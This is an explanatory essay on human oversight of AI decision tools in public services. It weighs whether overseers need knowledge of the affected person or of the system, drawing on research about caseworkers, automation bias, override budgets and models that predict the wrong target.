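# Human oversight of AI decisions: knowing the person affected and knowing the system

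## What an overseer of AI decisions is asked to do

Human oversight of AI means giving a person the job of checking what an AI system recommends or does, with the power to change or stop it. It matters most when the system's output is about people. Courts use models to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, welfare agencies to determine who qualifies for benefits, and employers to sort applicants. Often the model produces a risk score, a number estimating how likely an outcome is for a given person or case, and a human then makes or confirms the decision. Legislators have come to rely on this human check, and the European Union's AI Act requires oversight of every system it classes as high-risk. What the overseer must know to do the job is much less settled. The two obvious candidates are knowledge of the person affected by the decision and knowledge of the system that produced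 the score.

### A report, a score and a visit

For example, an official in a county child protection office might have ten minutes to decide whether to send a visitor to a family's home. A teacher has phoned to report that a seven-year-old boy has come to school hungry three days in a row, in the same clothes. The official also sees a risk score of 17 out of 20, which a model has computed from county records on the family. The office treats any score above 15 as a recommendation to visit. The official could badly frighten the family with a needless visit, or leave the boy in danger by not sending anyone.

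*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that estimates how likely children are to be removed from their home for neglect or abuse within two years. Child welfare workers see the estimate when they choose which cases to investigate. The county stresses that the tool does not dictate decisions and that supervisors have full discretion.

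The boy and his parents are the affected persons, the individuals the decision is about. The official is an overseer, a human with the task and the power to check, change or stop what an AI system recommends or does. If she decides against a visit despite the score of 17, that is an override, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. She does case-level oversight, which means checking individual decisions one at a time. Elsewhere in the county, an analyst may check a year of scores to see whether the model rates families on benefits too high, perhaps without learning any family's name. This is system-level oversight, which uses audits, statistics or testing to examine a system's behaviour across many decisions.

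In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose that the official holds two roles at once. She is part of the decision, because no visitor goes out until she approves the visit. She is also supposed to correct the model from outside. Only this second role counts as oversight in their strict sense, which requires that a person be systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene. An official who clicks "approve" on everything is still a necessary step in the process, but she isn't overseeing it. Baum and Laux think combining the roles has a drawback, because running the process makes a person familiar with it and may take away the critical distance needed to check it.

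Knowledge of the person affected or of the system could give the official a reason to distrust the score of 17 and override it. Suppose the teacher mentioned that the boy's mother went into hospital on Monday and that an aunt has since moved in. Neither fact is among the model inputs, the data the model uses about a case, so neither can have affected the score. Or suppose the official knows nothing more about the family, but knows that the model has counted every earlier report twice since a software update last month.

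### Four conditions, one of them open

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, so an overseer is effective when she has what a person needs to reduce it. They propose four conditions for this, and hold that each is necessary and that together they are sufficient.

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. If a manager quietly reverses every decision that departs from the score, the official has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.
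- **Epistemic access.** The overseer has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation".
- **Self-control.** The overseer can settle on any of the available courses of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can defeat this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due. The illustration in the paper is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overwrites high rankings for applicants of colour. Such a person may have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job needs.

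Sterz and colleagues hold that power, knowledge and self-control together also make up moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. On this account, if the official lacked the knowledge she needed, she was not an effective overseer, but she was not morally responsible for the failure either.

How much the official must know therefore depends on what "sufficient" means. Sterz and colleagues say epistemic access includes understanding what the system is doing, what state it is in, the risks and benefits, how to intervene and what would follow. They add that some cases may also call for knowledge of normative, social or cultural matters, and that expertise in the task helps. This does not settle whether the official has to know about the hospital. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness as deliberate, since different settings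 need different amounts of knowledge. That is reasonable in a general definition, but it leaves the decision to whoever designs the official's job.

Designers have mostly focused on helping overseers understand the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study of interfaces for overseers, observes that research on human-AI decision-making has concentrated on giving users enough understanding of the AI. Official guidance has a similar focus. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has published a self-assessment list for them, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It has items on training in the system's limits and possible failures, on displaying confidence scores with each output, and on expertise in the relevant domain, but none on knowing the affected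 person. One item calls for interfaces that mask sensitive data the review does not strictly need. There are good privacy reasons for this, but the masking could also hide the mother's hospital stay.

### What the Dagstuhl seminar added

In the summer of 2025, computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers spent a week discussing human oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Their report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), adopts the four conditions as the factors that determine whether oversight is effective. The participants held that several people may share the work rather than one person doing it alone, and that overseers need suitable training, interfaces and working conditions to meet the four conditions, though these supports are not themselves oversight. A working group on hiring software distinguished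 risks to individuals from aggregate risks such as long-term discrimination, and concluded that overseers have to review both single matches and the algorithm's overall performance.

The seminar led to a fuller framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which divides oversight into monitoring and intervening and arranges it in at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient works in the real-time layer. A designer who watches for a decline in the model's performance and retrains it works in the systemic layer. A compliance officer who uses patient reports to demand retraining works in the compliance layer. The real-time layer is roughly case-level oversight, and the systemic layer is system-level oversight.

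In this scheme, epistemic access is part of monitoring. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence of a problem is strong enough to justify stepping in. She can fail because a cue never reached her, because she did not notice it, or because she misread it. Their examples of cues include outputs that deviate from the expected distribution, violations of domain rules, valid confidence estimates, and signs that the system is running in conditions its training data did not cover. An official with access to cues like these might well catch the double counting. The aunt does not fit easily into any of these examples, although the framework leaves room for experts who judge outputs with "context-specific insights". The seminar's main advance on this point was to allow that different overseers may have different knowledge. It remains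 open whether the official in the real-time layer needs to know about the family.

### Green's objection

Green thinks the evidence is mostly against the assumption made so far, that a properly equipped overseer can tell a good output from a bad one. Green surveys 41 policy documents from around the world that mandate or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green draws three components from them: overseers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm's advice.

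An overseer who must understand the algorithm needs knowledge of the system, and one who must weigh everything relevant needs something close to knowledge of the person. Green finds little evidence that either requirement works as a remedy. In the experiments the article reviews, explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes led them to trust wrong recommendations more. People who tried to weigh a risk score against other considerations gave more weight to risk. Letting people disagree with the algorithm did not solve the problem either. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often departed from their risk tools, but typically to detain people whom the tool would have released.

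Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite available signs that it is wrong. An overseer makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when the official reads an alarming report, sees a score of 3 and closes the file. She makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice against the evidence, as when she reads about the aunt and sends the visitor anyway because the screen shows 17. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is most likely with systems that usually work, because it is then rational to attend to other things. Psychologists first studied the bias on older machines, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable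 the user is. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act names the bias and calls for overseers to be able "to remain aware" of it. Awareness may not help much, since Green cites studies in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

Some of the difficulty is statistical rather than psychological. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, gives the example of a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. Suppose, for simplicity, that every case has two possible answers and that the tool and the doctor make mistakes independently. They will disagree in 26% of cases, with the tool right in 18% and the doctor right in 8%. Overriding the tool at every disagreement would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%, while overriding it only in the 8%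 where the doctor is right would raise accuracy to 98%. To tell these cases apart, the doctor needs further information, such as a fact about the patient that the tool lacked, or the knowledge that the tool does badly on this sort of scan.

Green's evidence is less conclusive here than it first looks. It shows that overrides are bad on average, across overseers who knew very different things. The experiments on explanations do count against one way of teaching overseers about the system. The article's evidence on knowledge of the person is mixed. Judges see the defendant and still override badly, which suggests that meeting the person is not enough. But Green also cites a study of the Allegheny tool in which staff overrode many of its errors.

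Green proposes moving the burden of oversight from the frontline worker to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and win public approval. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could handle most of the decision-making. Where the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, humans should decide alone. In mixed cases, humans should decide by default, using the algorithm only if trials show that it improves their decisions. Green would have the agency change or drop a model that ignores something essential. That works for a factor that recurs across many families, but it is harder to see how it would apply to a fact specific to one family, such as an aunt who moved in on Tuesday.

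### Two meanings of "effective"

Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines effective oversight more broadly, as preventing or mitigating harm and also promoting fairness. Oversight can reduce harm without promoting fairness, so it helps to keep the two separate.

An official can be effective at reducing errors, so that decisions turn out better overall than they would have without her, with fewer pointless visits and fewer children left in danger. In principle, one can check this against outcomes. She can also be effective at ensuring fair treatment, so that the decision process gives each family what it was owed, which might include having someone consider its actual circumstances. If the score is more accurate than the official and she follows it every time, errors may be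 as low as possible. But when the mother comes home from hospital and asks why a stranger has been through her kitchen, the true answer is that nobody considered whether she had been ill. An official who telephoned every family and listened to them might treat them all with more respect and still send visitors to the wrong homes more often.

Attention to individuals does not guarantee fairness either. Families in similar circumstances should also be treated alike, and discretion can lead to unequal treatment. Green reports that judges often make harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

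### Four claims about what the overseer must know

There are four competing claims about what the official has to know, assuming she meets the other three conditions (she has the authority, is alert and means well).

| Claim | Exact statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the person is necessary | An overseer who lacks it cannot be effective, however well she knows the system | Overseers who know nothing about the person beyond the model inputs, and whose overrides still improve decisions |
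| Knowledge of the system is necessary | An overseer who lacks it cannot be effective, however well she knows the person | Overseers who know next to nothing about the model, and whose overrides still improve decisions |
| Either is sufficient | An overseer who has one kind of knowledge can be effective without the other | Overseers with ample knowledge of one kind only, whose overrides leave decisions no better or make them worse |
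| Both are needed | An overseer who lacks either kind cannot be effective | Anything that defeats one of the two claims of necessity |

"Both are needed" combines the two claims of necessity, and "either is sufficient" contradicts each of them. The EDPS checklist fits a mixed position, that knowledge of the system is necessary and knowledge of the person is optional. Another mixed position, close to Green's, is that both are needed but are often not enough even together.

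The claims concern oversight of individual cases, so they don't require the analyst with a year of scores to get to know each family. In the table, "improve decisions", like "effective", can mean reducing errors or treating people fairly, so a claim may be true of errors and false of fair treatment. An official who knows the model's faults thoroughly but knows nothing about the family might make very few mistakes and still give the mother grounds for complaint about how she was treated.

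## What it means to know the affected person

The claim that an official must know the person she decides about is older than the risk score. It comes mainly from research on frontline public services, much of which starts from Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Lipsky looked at schools, police forces, welfare departments, lower courts and legal services offices, and argued that their workers have a lot in common. He calls them street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with people and have discretion over their cases. Discretion is the room an official has to choose among permitted decisions. A police officer chooses whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook. A prison guard can report an inmate for "silent insolence" if he judges that the inmate gave him a dirty look.

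Lipsky's best-known claim is that the choices frontline workers make, added together, are the policy. A legislature may promise help to every family in need, but what a family actually gets depends on the worker at the counter, and therefore on what that worker knows.

### From rules to encounters

The argument for knowing the affected person starts from the limits of rules written in advance, which do not fit every case. Somebody has to decide the cases they don't fit, and doing that well takes facts that come up only in an encounter with the person.

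Lipsky gives most of the support for the claim that rules run out. Some situations are too complicated for instructions. No manual could tell a police officer how to step into every fight, and Lipsky suspects that officers would stay off the street if their superiors issued one. Other situations call for a response to the human being involved. Uniform sentences might make criminal justice more equal, but people also want judges to take account of the circumstances of a particular offence. Writing more rules doesn't necessarily help. Lipsky found that welfare regulations were encyclopedic and changed constantly, so staff could follow only the most basic ones and had to pick among the rest. (Lipsky has another, less flattering explanation for why discretion survives, which is that it makes workers think better of themselves and leads clients to feel that their welfare is in the worker's hands.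 That is no reason to think discretion leads to better decisions.)

In *When the State Meets the Street*, the political theorist Bernardo Zacka (2017) argues that public services have to be efficient, fair, responsive to individual needs and respectful, and that these standards often conflict. An agency can write some of the compromises into its procedures, but if it writes in too many, it prejudges cases that nobody has seen yet. So states leave much of the weighing of these standards to the officials "closest to individual cases and best acquainted with their specificities".

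This step does not necessarily follow, because an agency can instead accept some badly fitting decisions. It might reasonably do so if letting officials make exceptions would cause more harm than the bad fit. Lipsky describes reformers alternating between limiting staff discretion and relying on it. Some health planners scripted ambulance dispatch so that untrained staff could recognise an emergency, while others replaced untrained admission clerks with health professionals, hoping they would be more sensitive to patients.

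The last step, that the necessary facts come up only in the encounter, needs the most care. In the county example, the official learned from the teacher that the boy's mother was in hospital and that an aunt had moved in. The county could add a field for adults who joined the household in the past week, and if staff asked every caller about it, the model could use the answer. An encounter offers the chance to learn something that nobody had thought to add a field for, and which facts those are will change whenever the county changes its forms.

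Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno doubt that officials see themselves as filling gaps in rules. They collected stories from police officers, teachers and counsellors about fair and unfair treatment in their own agencies. They distinguish two narratives in these stories: the worker as a state agent, who applies law and procedure to a case, and the worker as a citizen agent, who first judges who the person is and what they deserve, then looks for a way to make the rules fit. In *Social Equities and Inequities in Practice* (2012), they therefore question the usual account of frontline work as a struggle over implementation, control and discretion, and describe workers as agents and pragmatists instead. If they are right, many decisions, including easy ones, start from knowledge of the person. That also makes this knowledge more dangerous, because a view of what someone deserves can be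 based on favouritism or a stereotype.

### Record, report, meeting, relationship

"Knowing the person" can mean having very different amounts of knowledge. An official may have a stored record, a current report, an impression from one meeting, or a long relationship with the person.

The stored record is whatever the agency already has on file. It is easy to consult and may go back years. It is also the source most likely to be among the model's inputs, so the official may learn little from it that the score doesn't already reflect. The record is also somebody's interpretation. Zacka notes that frontline workers have to turn a client's story into an administrative case, which takes some "creative redescription and force-fitting". If someone wrote three years ago that the boy's mother was uncooperative, the official can't tell from the note whether she was hiding something or had just come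 off a night shift.

A report such as the teacher's phone call is current and specific, but second-hand. The official hears only what the teacher noticed, remembered and thought worth mentioning.

In a meeting, the official can ask a question and follow up on an unexpected answer, which a form with fixed fields does not allow. But a meeting shows only one day in a family's life, and people are careful in front of someone with power over them. Zacka worked for eight months as a receptionist at an anti-poverty agency in the northeastern United States, and on the first day had to turn away people who had come for help with winter fuel bills but had no appointment. Most of them held back their anger. Zacka guessed that they did not want to alienate the person who controlled their access to that help.

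A long relationship gives an official a sense of what is normal for the person affected. A teacher who has had a boy in class for a year will notice that he has stopped putting up his hand. The person may also come to trust the official and share things they would keep from a stranger. How often such relationships form depends on the job. Zacka points out that social workers see the same clients repeatedly, while encounters with the police are often one-off.

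To override a score for good reason, an official often needs private information, meaning information about a case that the overseer has and the model does not. Knowing a family better does not always provide it. She may know the family very well and still have no private information, if everything she knows is also in the county's records. A phone call about Monday's hospital admission is more useful to her than what a friend of ten years can tell her, if that friend last saw the family in the summer.

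Many overseers of AI systems probably have less contact with the affected person than this literature assumes. In Zacka's account, street-level work requires direct contact with clients. This can include emergency call operators, who hear people without seeing them, but not tax-office staff who transcribe data from returns. An official who reads a score and a file without contacting anyone is in much the same position as the transcribers.

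Knowing the affected person differs from professional expertise about kinds of case. Suppose the official has learned over twenty years that when a child arrives hungry several days running, the cause is usually a sudden crisis at home and only occasionally long-term neglect. This knowledge is valuable, but she could have it without knowing anything about this boy. If a different family had an identical file, her expertise would apply equally well to them, but what she knows about the aunt would not. The distinction matters for interpreting the evidence, because an experienced official who outperforms a model may have done so through expertise alone. It also matters for official guidance, since the domain expertise on the European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist is knowledge of kinds of case.

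### Rethinking the rule before deciding

The computer scientists Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, use Lipsky's theory to explain why automated decisions can seem so obtuse. They argue that when an official meets a case unlike any she has seen, she can ask what the rule is for and adjust her reading of it before she decides. A trained classifier applies the boundary it already has between cases that get one answer and cases that get another, sometimes with high confidence. Any correction comes after it has decided, when someone complains or engineers retrain it.

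One of their examples is Facebook's policy on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 that the company was acting against photographs of them breastfeeding, it changed its rules to allow such pictures. Moderators then had to decide whether the exception applied if the baby wasn't feeding, or if an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. They argued about the reasons behind the exception and drew the line accordingly. An algorithm that had learned its boundary beforehand would have kept or removed each picture without that argument.

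This is a good reason to want judgement in the process, but a weaker reason to want knowledge of the person. The moderators knew nothing about the women in the photographs and needed only what was in the picture. Their advantage was that they could rethink the rule. The official who hears about the aunt has a different advantage. She may accept the county's rule but know a fact that the model lacks.

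The argument from private information also holds up better than the argument from reflection. Alkhatib and Bernstein argued that a classifier can revise its reading of a rule only after the decision, and this is still true of a conventional risk score. But current language models can read a policy and a description of an unusual case, and reason about what the policy is for before answering, though they may do it badly. However well they reason, they won't know about an aunt whom nobody has mentioned.

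Alkhatib and Bernstein also offer a theory with illustrations, so they show what officials can do with a new case but not how often busy officials do it.

### What Danish caseworkers wanted from AI

In October 2019, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller held a workshop in Denmark to ask caseworkers which decisions they would hand over, described in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (2021). The 35 to 40 participants came from various public services, and nine or ten had worked in job centres. They discussed an invented client, a 40-year-old with two children, training in IT, arthritis and early signs of depression. In the scenario, the client goes from "job-ready" to "activity-ready", the Danish category for people not yet able to take a job. The caseworkers then voted on four decisions.

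| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether a "soft start" on an internship is right | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to move the client to a less demanding internship on health grounds | 1 | 13 | 7 |

The caseworkers were mostly against automation but open to advice from an algorithm. Several thought the advice would help them persuade other people. Medical records cost the job centre money, and an algorithm's recommendation could help persuade a manager to pay for them. It could also help persuade the client. One caseworker imagined telling a client that most people in their situation had benefited from this kind of internship. The caseworkers were happy to get this knowledge about types of case from a machine.

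Later interviews with job-centre staff showed that requesting medical records was a complicated decision, although it had looked like the easiest one to automate. If a client lost a job over a quarrel with the boss, health is the wrong place to start. Another client may be about to leave a psychiatric hospital while doctors are still working out the diagnosis. Some clients take the request as a sign of distrust or an act of power, so asking at the wrong moment can damage the relationship that the rest of the casework depends on. Even when a law requires the records, the caseworker still has to judge whether a client will feel accused if she asks that day.

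One of the caseworkers interviewed had a client who had used cannabis for years. This did not legally exempt her from the duties of a job-ready person, which include two job applications a week. The caseworker still registered her as on sick leave until their next meeting so that she could start voluntary treatment. The caseworker expected that the woman would otherwise either not get to treatment or miss her job centre appointments and face a financial penalty.

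Flügge and colleagues treat the votes with caution for this reason. Caseworkers who discussed an invented person in the abstract underestimated how much their decisions about real people depended on context. The study does not show that the context led to better decisions, though. Nobody followed up the woman on sick leave to see whether she did better than she would have under the ordinary rules. The interviews establish that experienced staff believe they need to know the person, and that some of this knowledge concerns when to act as well as what to do.

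They also show that this knowledge can be second-hand. During nine hours of observation, much of what caseworkers knew about a client came from colleagues' notes, which might mention depression or a short temper. A caseworker who reads such a note before a meeting knows more about the person than she could learn from the formal fields, even if they have never met.

### Getting the right answer out of the software

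Rules can stop officials from providing what they know a person needs. Lipsky describes an example from American veterans' hospitals, long before doctors there had risk scores. The only outpatients the hospitals could treat were those who needed tests or care before an expected admission. Few patients on the pre-admission lists were ever admitted. When the veterans' administration allowed outpatient treatment, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved directly to the new programme. Lipsky infers that the doctors had been using the pre-admission exception to treat people they never expected to admit.

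*Displacement as Regulation* (Raso, 2017) studied decision-making in Ontario Works, the province's welfare programme, after it introduced new case management software. Such software can turn caseworkers into data entry clerks who type in facts and receive a decision. But the caseworkers learned to translate and enter a client's information so that the decision better matched their own reading of the client's needs and of welfare law. They called this manipulating the system. Their colleagues knew about it, but programme managers, auditors and benefit recipients could not see it.

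Suppose that software treats two adults at one address as a couple and cuts their benefits, and that a client has moved into a friend's spare room. A caseworker who knows the client can see that the result is wrong, but she can't change it unless she also knows which entry triggers the cut. If she knows about the entry but has never asked about the living arrangements, she has no reason to change anything. The knowledge of the system she needs is fairly narrow, since she has to know which entries lead to which results but not how often the software errs.

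Raso's study is therefore good evidence that the two kinds of knowledge can work together. It does not show whether the resulting decisions were right, because the standard was the caseworkers' own view of what the client needed and the law required. An official with a mistaken view could use the same skill to reach the wrong decision.

The secrecy also creates problems. A caseworker who adjusts an entry is recorded as having followed the software, so no override appears in the statistics. An analyst doing system-level oversight would see that users hardly ever override the program and might conclude that it works well. If the agency later trained a model on those records, the training data would include entries that caseworkers had adjusted to suit an older program. This may be a wider problem. *Workarounds to Mandated Data Practices* (2026), an ethnographic study based on observation and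 focus groups, examines how staff get around required data entry in Canadian child welfare and homelessness organisations.

### Teachers and nurses

If knowing the person improves decisions, the improvement should be clearest when the decision-maker has known them for a long time. England ran something like a test of this in 2020, when the government cancelled the summer school exams because of the pandemic. Schools submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then set the final grades with an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's results in earlier years. After protests, the government let pupils have the grade their school had submitted if it was higher than the calculated one.

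A teacher could recognise an exceptional pupil at a school with a weak record. Under the algorithm, the top grade might be out of her reach, however good her work, because few earlier pupils there had achieved it. But the government's reversal doesn't show that the teachers were more accurate overall. Nobody sat the exams, so there are no marks to check either set of grades against. Teachers also had reason to be generous to pupils they knew and liked, particularly those on the border between two grades.

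Ofqual's algorithm used teachers' rankings of their pupils in most cases, but replaced their judgement of the general standard. This was somewhat reasonable, because a teacher learns a lot in a year about which of two pupils is stronger, and much less about how the whole class compares with classes elsewhere. But the scheme failed exceptional pupils, because even a pupil ranked first could not get a higher grade than the school's past results allowed.

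Hospital nurses are a more promising case, because hospitals record whether patients get better or worse. Many hospitals calculate an early warning score from measurements such as pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate. Many also let nurses call for urgent help if they are worried, even when the score is normal. A nurse who has looked after a man for three nights may notice a change that the score doesn't measure, for example that he has stopped complaining about the food.

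Measuring the accuracy of such worry takes care. If a worried nurse calls a doctor and the treatment works, the patient never deteriorates, and a simple count would record a correct warning as a false alarm. Researchers would also have to separate acquaintance from expertise, since an experienced nurse may recognise a dangerous pallor in a patient she met a minute ago. To do this, they would have to compare nurses of similar experience who do and do not already know the patient. Without this comparison, a finding that worry predicts deterioration would show that nurses add something to the score, but not that they do so by knowing the person.

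### When there is no time to know anyone

The most serious doubts about knowing the person come from the same tradition that argued for it. Lipsky thought officials should ideally respond to individuals, but found that they mostly can't. With huge caseloads and too few resources, they have to deal with people in bulk. Teachers develop techniques for handling a class, and police officers learn to recognise types of confrontation and respond accordingly. At best, Lipsky writes, officials invent benign forms of mass processing. The Danish caseworkers were responsible for up to 50 clients or met new ones every day, and some feared that under such pressure they would simply follow an algorithm's suggestions.

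Zacka's account of the reception desk shows how quickly this happens. The agency served close to 100,000 families a year across sixteen sites. On the first morning, less than three hours into the work, a man with two screaming children shouted at Zacka when he learned that the office could not see him. Zacka felt sympathy, then an urge to put the man in his place, and finally fell back on "I'm sorry, but I'm just doing my job". Zacka argues that the pressure of such encounters pushes officials towards one of three narrow attitudes: that of the indifferent official, the enforcer or the caregiver. Each gives some relief from the conflicting demands of the job. So meeting a person can give an official facts about them, but forty such meetings a day can wear down the official's ability to notice those facts.

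In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2024) measured how far caseworkers decide by category, using records of homelessness services in St Louis, Missouri, from 2007 to 2014. At the time, caseworkers had no explicit formula for assigning households to services. The main options were emergency shelter and transitional housing, which is more intensive and generally better at preventing a return to homelessness. The researchers trained models to predict the caseworkers' choices from 34 recorded features, such as age, income, disability and earlier calls to a hotline.

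Pokharel and colleagues measured their models' success by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen household that received a service than to a randomly chosen one that did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Decision trees with at most four levels of yes-or-no questions reached about 0.76 for shelter and 0.87 for transitional housing. A more complex model reached about 0.95 and 0.94. The researchers take this as good news, since it means caseworkers treated similar households consistently. It is less welcome to anyone who thinks good decisions depend on facts outside the file, because if a model can reproduce most of the choices from the file, such facts can't have changed very many of them.

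A partial reply is that some recorded features, such as substance abuse, may be in the file only because somebody talked to the household. If so, the model could be predicting decisions from what caseworkers learned in those conversations. Knowing the person would then matter for producing the record, but matter less for the decision once the record exists.

Pokharel and colleagues also looked at the choices that the short trees failed to predict, which they treat as discretion. There were 3,065 of these among 12,546 households, or nearly a quarter. In 688 cases the tree predicted shelter and the caseworker chose transitional housing. The researchers estimated how much transitional housing would lower each household's chance of returning to homelessness compared with shelter. The estimated benefit was higher for these 688 households than for any of a thousand random groups of the same size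 for whom the tree had also predicted shelter. In another 749 cases the tree predicted transitional housing and the caseworker chose shelter. The estimated loss for these households was about what one would expect from picking at random, whereas ideally they would have had little to lose.

So discretion seems to have helped when caseworkers moved people up, and to have made no clear difference when they moved people down. This is encouraging about caseworkers' judgement, but we can learn little from it about the value of knowing the person. The estimates of benefit come from a statistical model of recorded data, so two households with identical files get identical estimates, whatever the caseworker knew about them. The 688 stand out because of something in their files that the four-level trees were too simple to capture. Noticing it looks more like expertise about kinds of case than knowledge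 of a particular person. If caseworkers were also acting on private information, this method could not properly measure how much that helped.

A later paper, *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026), suggests another reason why the effects of private information are hard to see. It treats overrides as a limited budget. Housing slots run out and managers tolerate only so many exceptions, so using an override today can leave the caseworker with one fewer next week. In the paper's model, the default gives each available place to the more vulnerable of two households, and the caseworker may give it to the other if that household would benefit more. She should do so only if the gain exceeds the expected value of saving the override.

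Suppose an overseer has two decisions to go and one override left. Half the time the default is already best, and in the other half an override brings an average gain of 10. Saving the override for the last decision is then worth 5 on average, so she should use it now only for a gain of at least 5. With more decisions ahead, she should wait for a case with an enormous gain if there are a few of them, but use her overrides early and routinely if the gains are all fairly similar. Multiplying every gain by the same amount doesn't change when she should override, because the value of waiting rises in proportion.

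The St Louis records fit, in some respects, the idea that officials can make only a limited number of exceptions. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards types of housing where recent departures had freed places. They also overrode more on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, although Pokharel and colleagues caution that staffing and intake schedules could explain this. If capacity shapes overrides, an official may know about the aunt, see that the score is wrong and still let it stand because she has used up her exceptions on other families. Her override rate would then be a poor measure of how well she knows the people she decides about.

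## What it means to know the system

The official in the county office could also doubt the score of 17 for reasons unrelated to the family. Knowing the system means understanding what a model uses, what it predicts, and how often and where it errs. An overseer may know a little or a lot of this, and only some of it helps with the boy's case.

### From an error rate to a live signal

Suppose the county tells the official that one recommendation in ten is wrong. This overall error rate helps her decide how much time to spend checking, and whether the model is better than her own judgement on average. She can't learn anything about the boy from it, because the rate is the same for every family. She also can't tell from it which kind of error the model makes. A model that sends visitors to the wrong homes and one that misses children in danger could both be wrong in 10% of cases.

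She would get more from knowing where the errors cluster. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used a language model, Llama 3.1, to check whether each case note showed progress on an activity in the family's service plan, such as a parent learning to control his anger. One researcher read the same notes, about 6,000 from 100 cases, and the team compared the two sets of results.

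| Length of case | Agreement with the human reader | Irrelevant notes the model marked as relevant | Relevant notes the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388 days or more | 73.0% | 38.2% | 13.4% |

A supervisor who had seen these figures would be more suspicious of a "yes" in a long case than in a short one. Knowing the causes of the errors would help her more than the figures, because she could check a single note for them. The researchers traced these causes by reading the notes. If an activity mentioned a safety plan, the model tended to count any text about safety. The model also counted an action by anyone as an action by the right parent, because the team had removed people's names.

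With a list of the model's inputs, the official can check whether the model already used something she has learned, such as the aunt's arrival. Without the list, she might lower her estimate of the risk because of a fact the model had already used. Moon and colleagues also cite research on child welfare tools that used a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers to predict maltreatment. An official who knows this can ask who wrote "uncooperative" in the file, and why. She can't tell from the list alone how much the entry affected the prediction.

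### Predicting the wrong thing

Developers can train a model to predict something other than what the decision-maker needs to know. If the county's model, like the Allegheny tool, predicts removal from the home within two years, its score does not directly show whether a hungry boy needs a visitor today. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes an American healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. Its predictions of spending looked sound for each racial group, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

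Zhang and Coston focus on a fault that is harder to see, which they call decision dependency. Past decisions changed the outcomes in the data. Suppose *X* is a family's recorded inputs, *Y* is whether someone reported the family again, and *T* is the county's decision, with 1 for a visit and 0 for none. *Y*(0) is whether someone would have reported the family again without a visit. A model trained on all the records estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome under the county's past practice, but the official needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the risk if she sends nobody.

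A model's risk estimate can be much lower than the risk a family would face without help. Suppose a county has 100 families with similar files. It visits 80 of them, and 8 of those come to its attention again. It doesn't visit the other 20, and 10 of those come to its attention again. A model trained on all 100 would put the risk at 18%, although the risk without a visit may be nearer 50%. An official who read 18% as a reason not to visit would withdraw the help that had kept the number low.

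One remedy is to train the model only on families that had no visit. This gives the right answer if two assumptions hold. Some families of every relevant type must have gone without a visit, and among families with the same recorded inputs, the choice to visit must have been unrelated to how they would have fared without one. Unrecorded information undermines the second assumption. If earlier officials visited the families whose teachers sounded most worried, and nobody recorded the worry, the unvisited families were safer than their files suggest, and the model would understate the risk. So when officials act on what they know about a person without recording it, they make the model's predictions harder to interpret.

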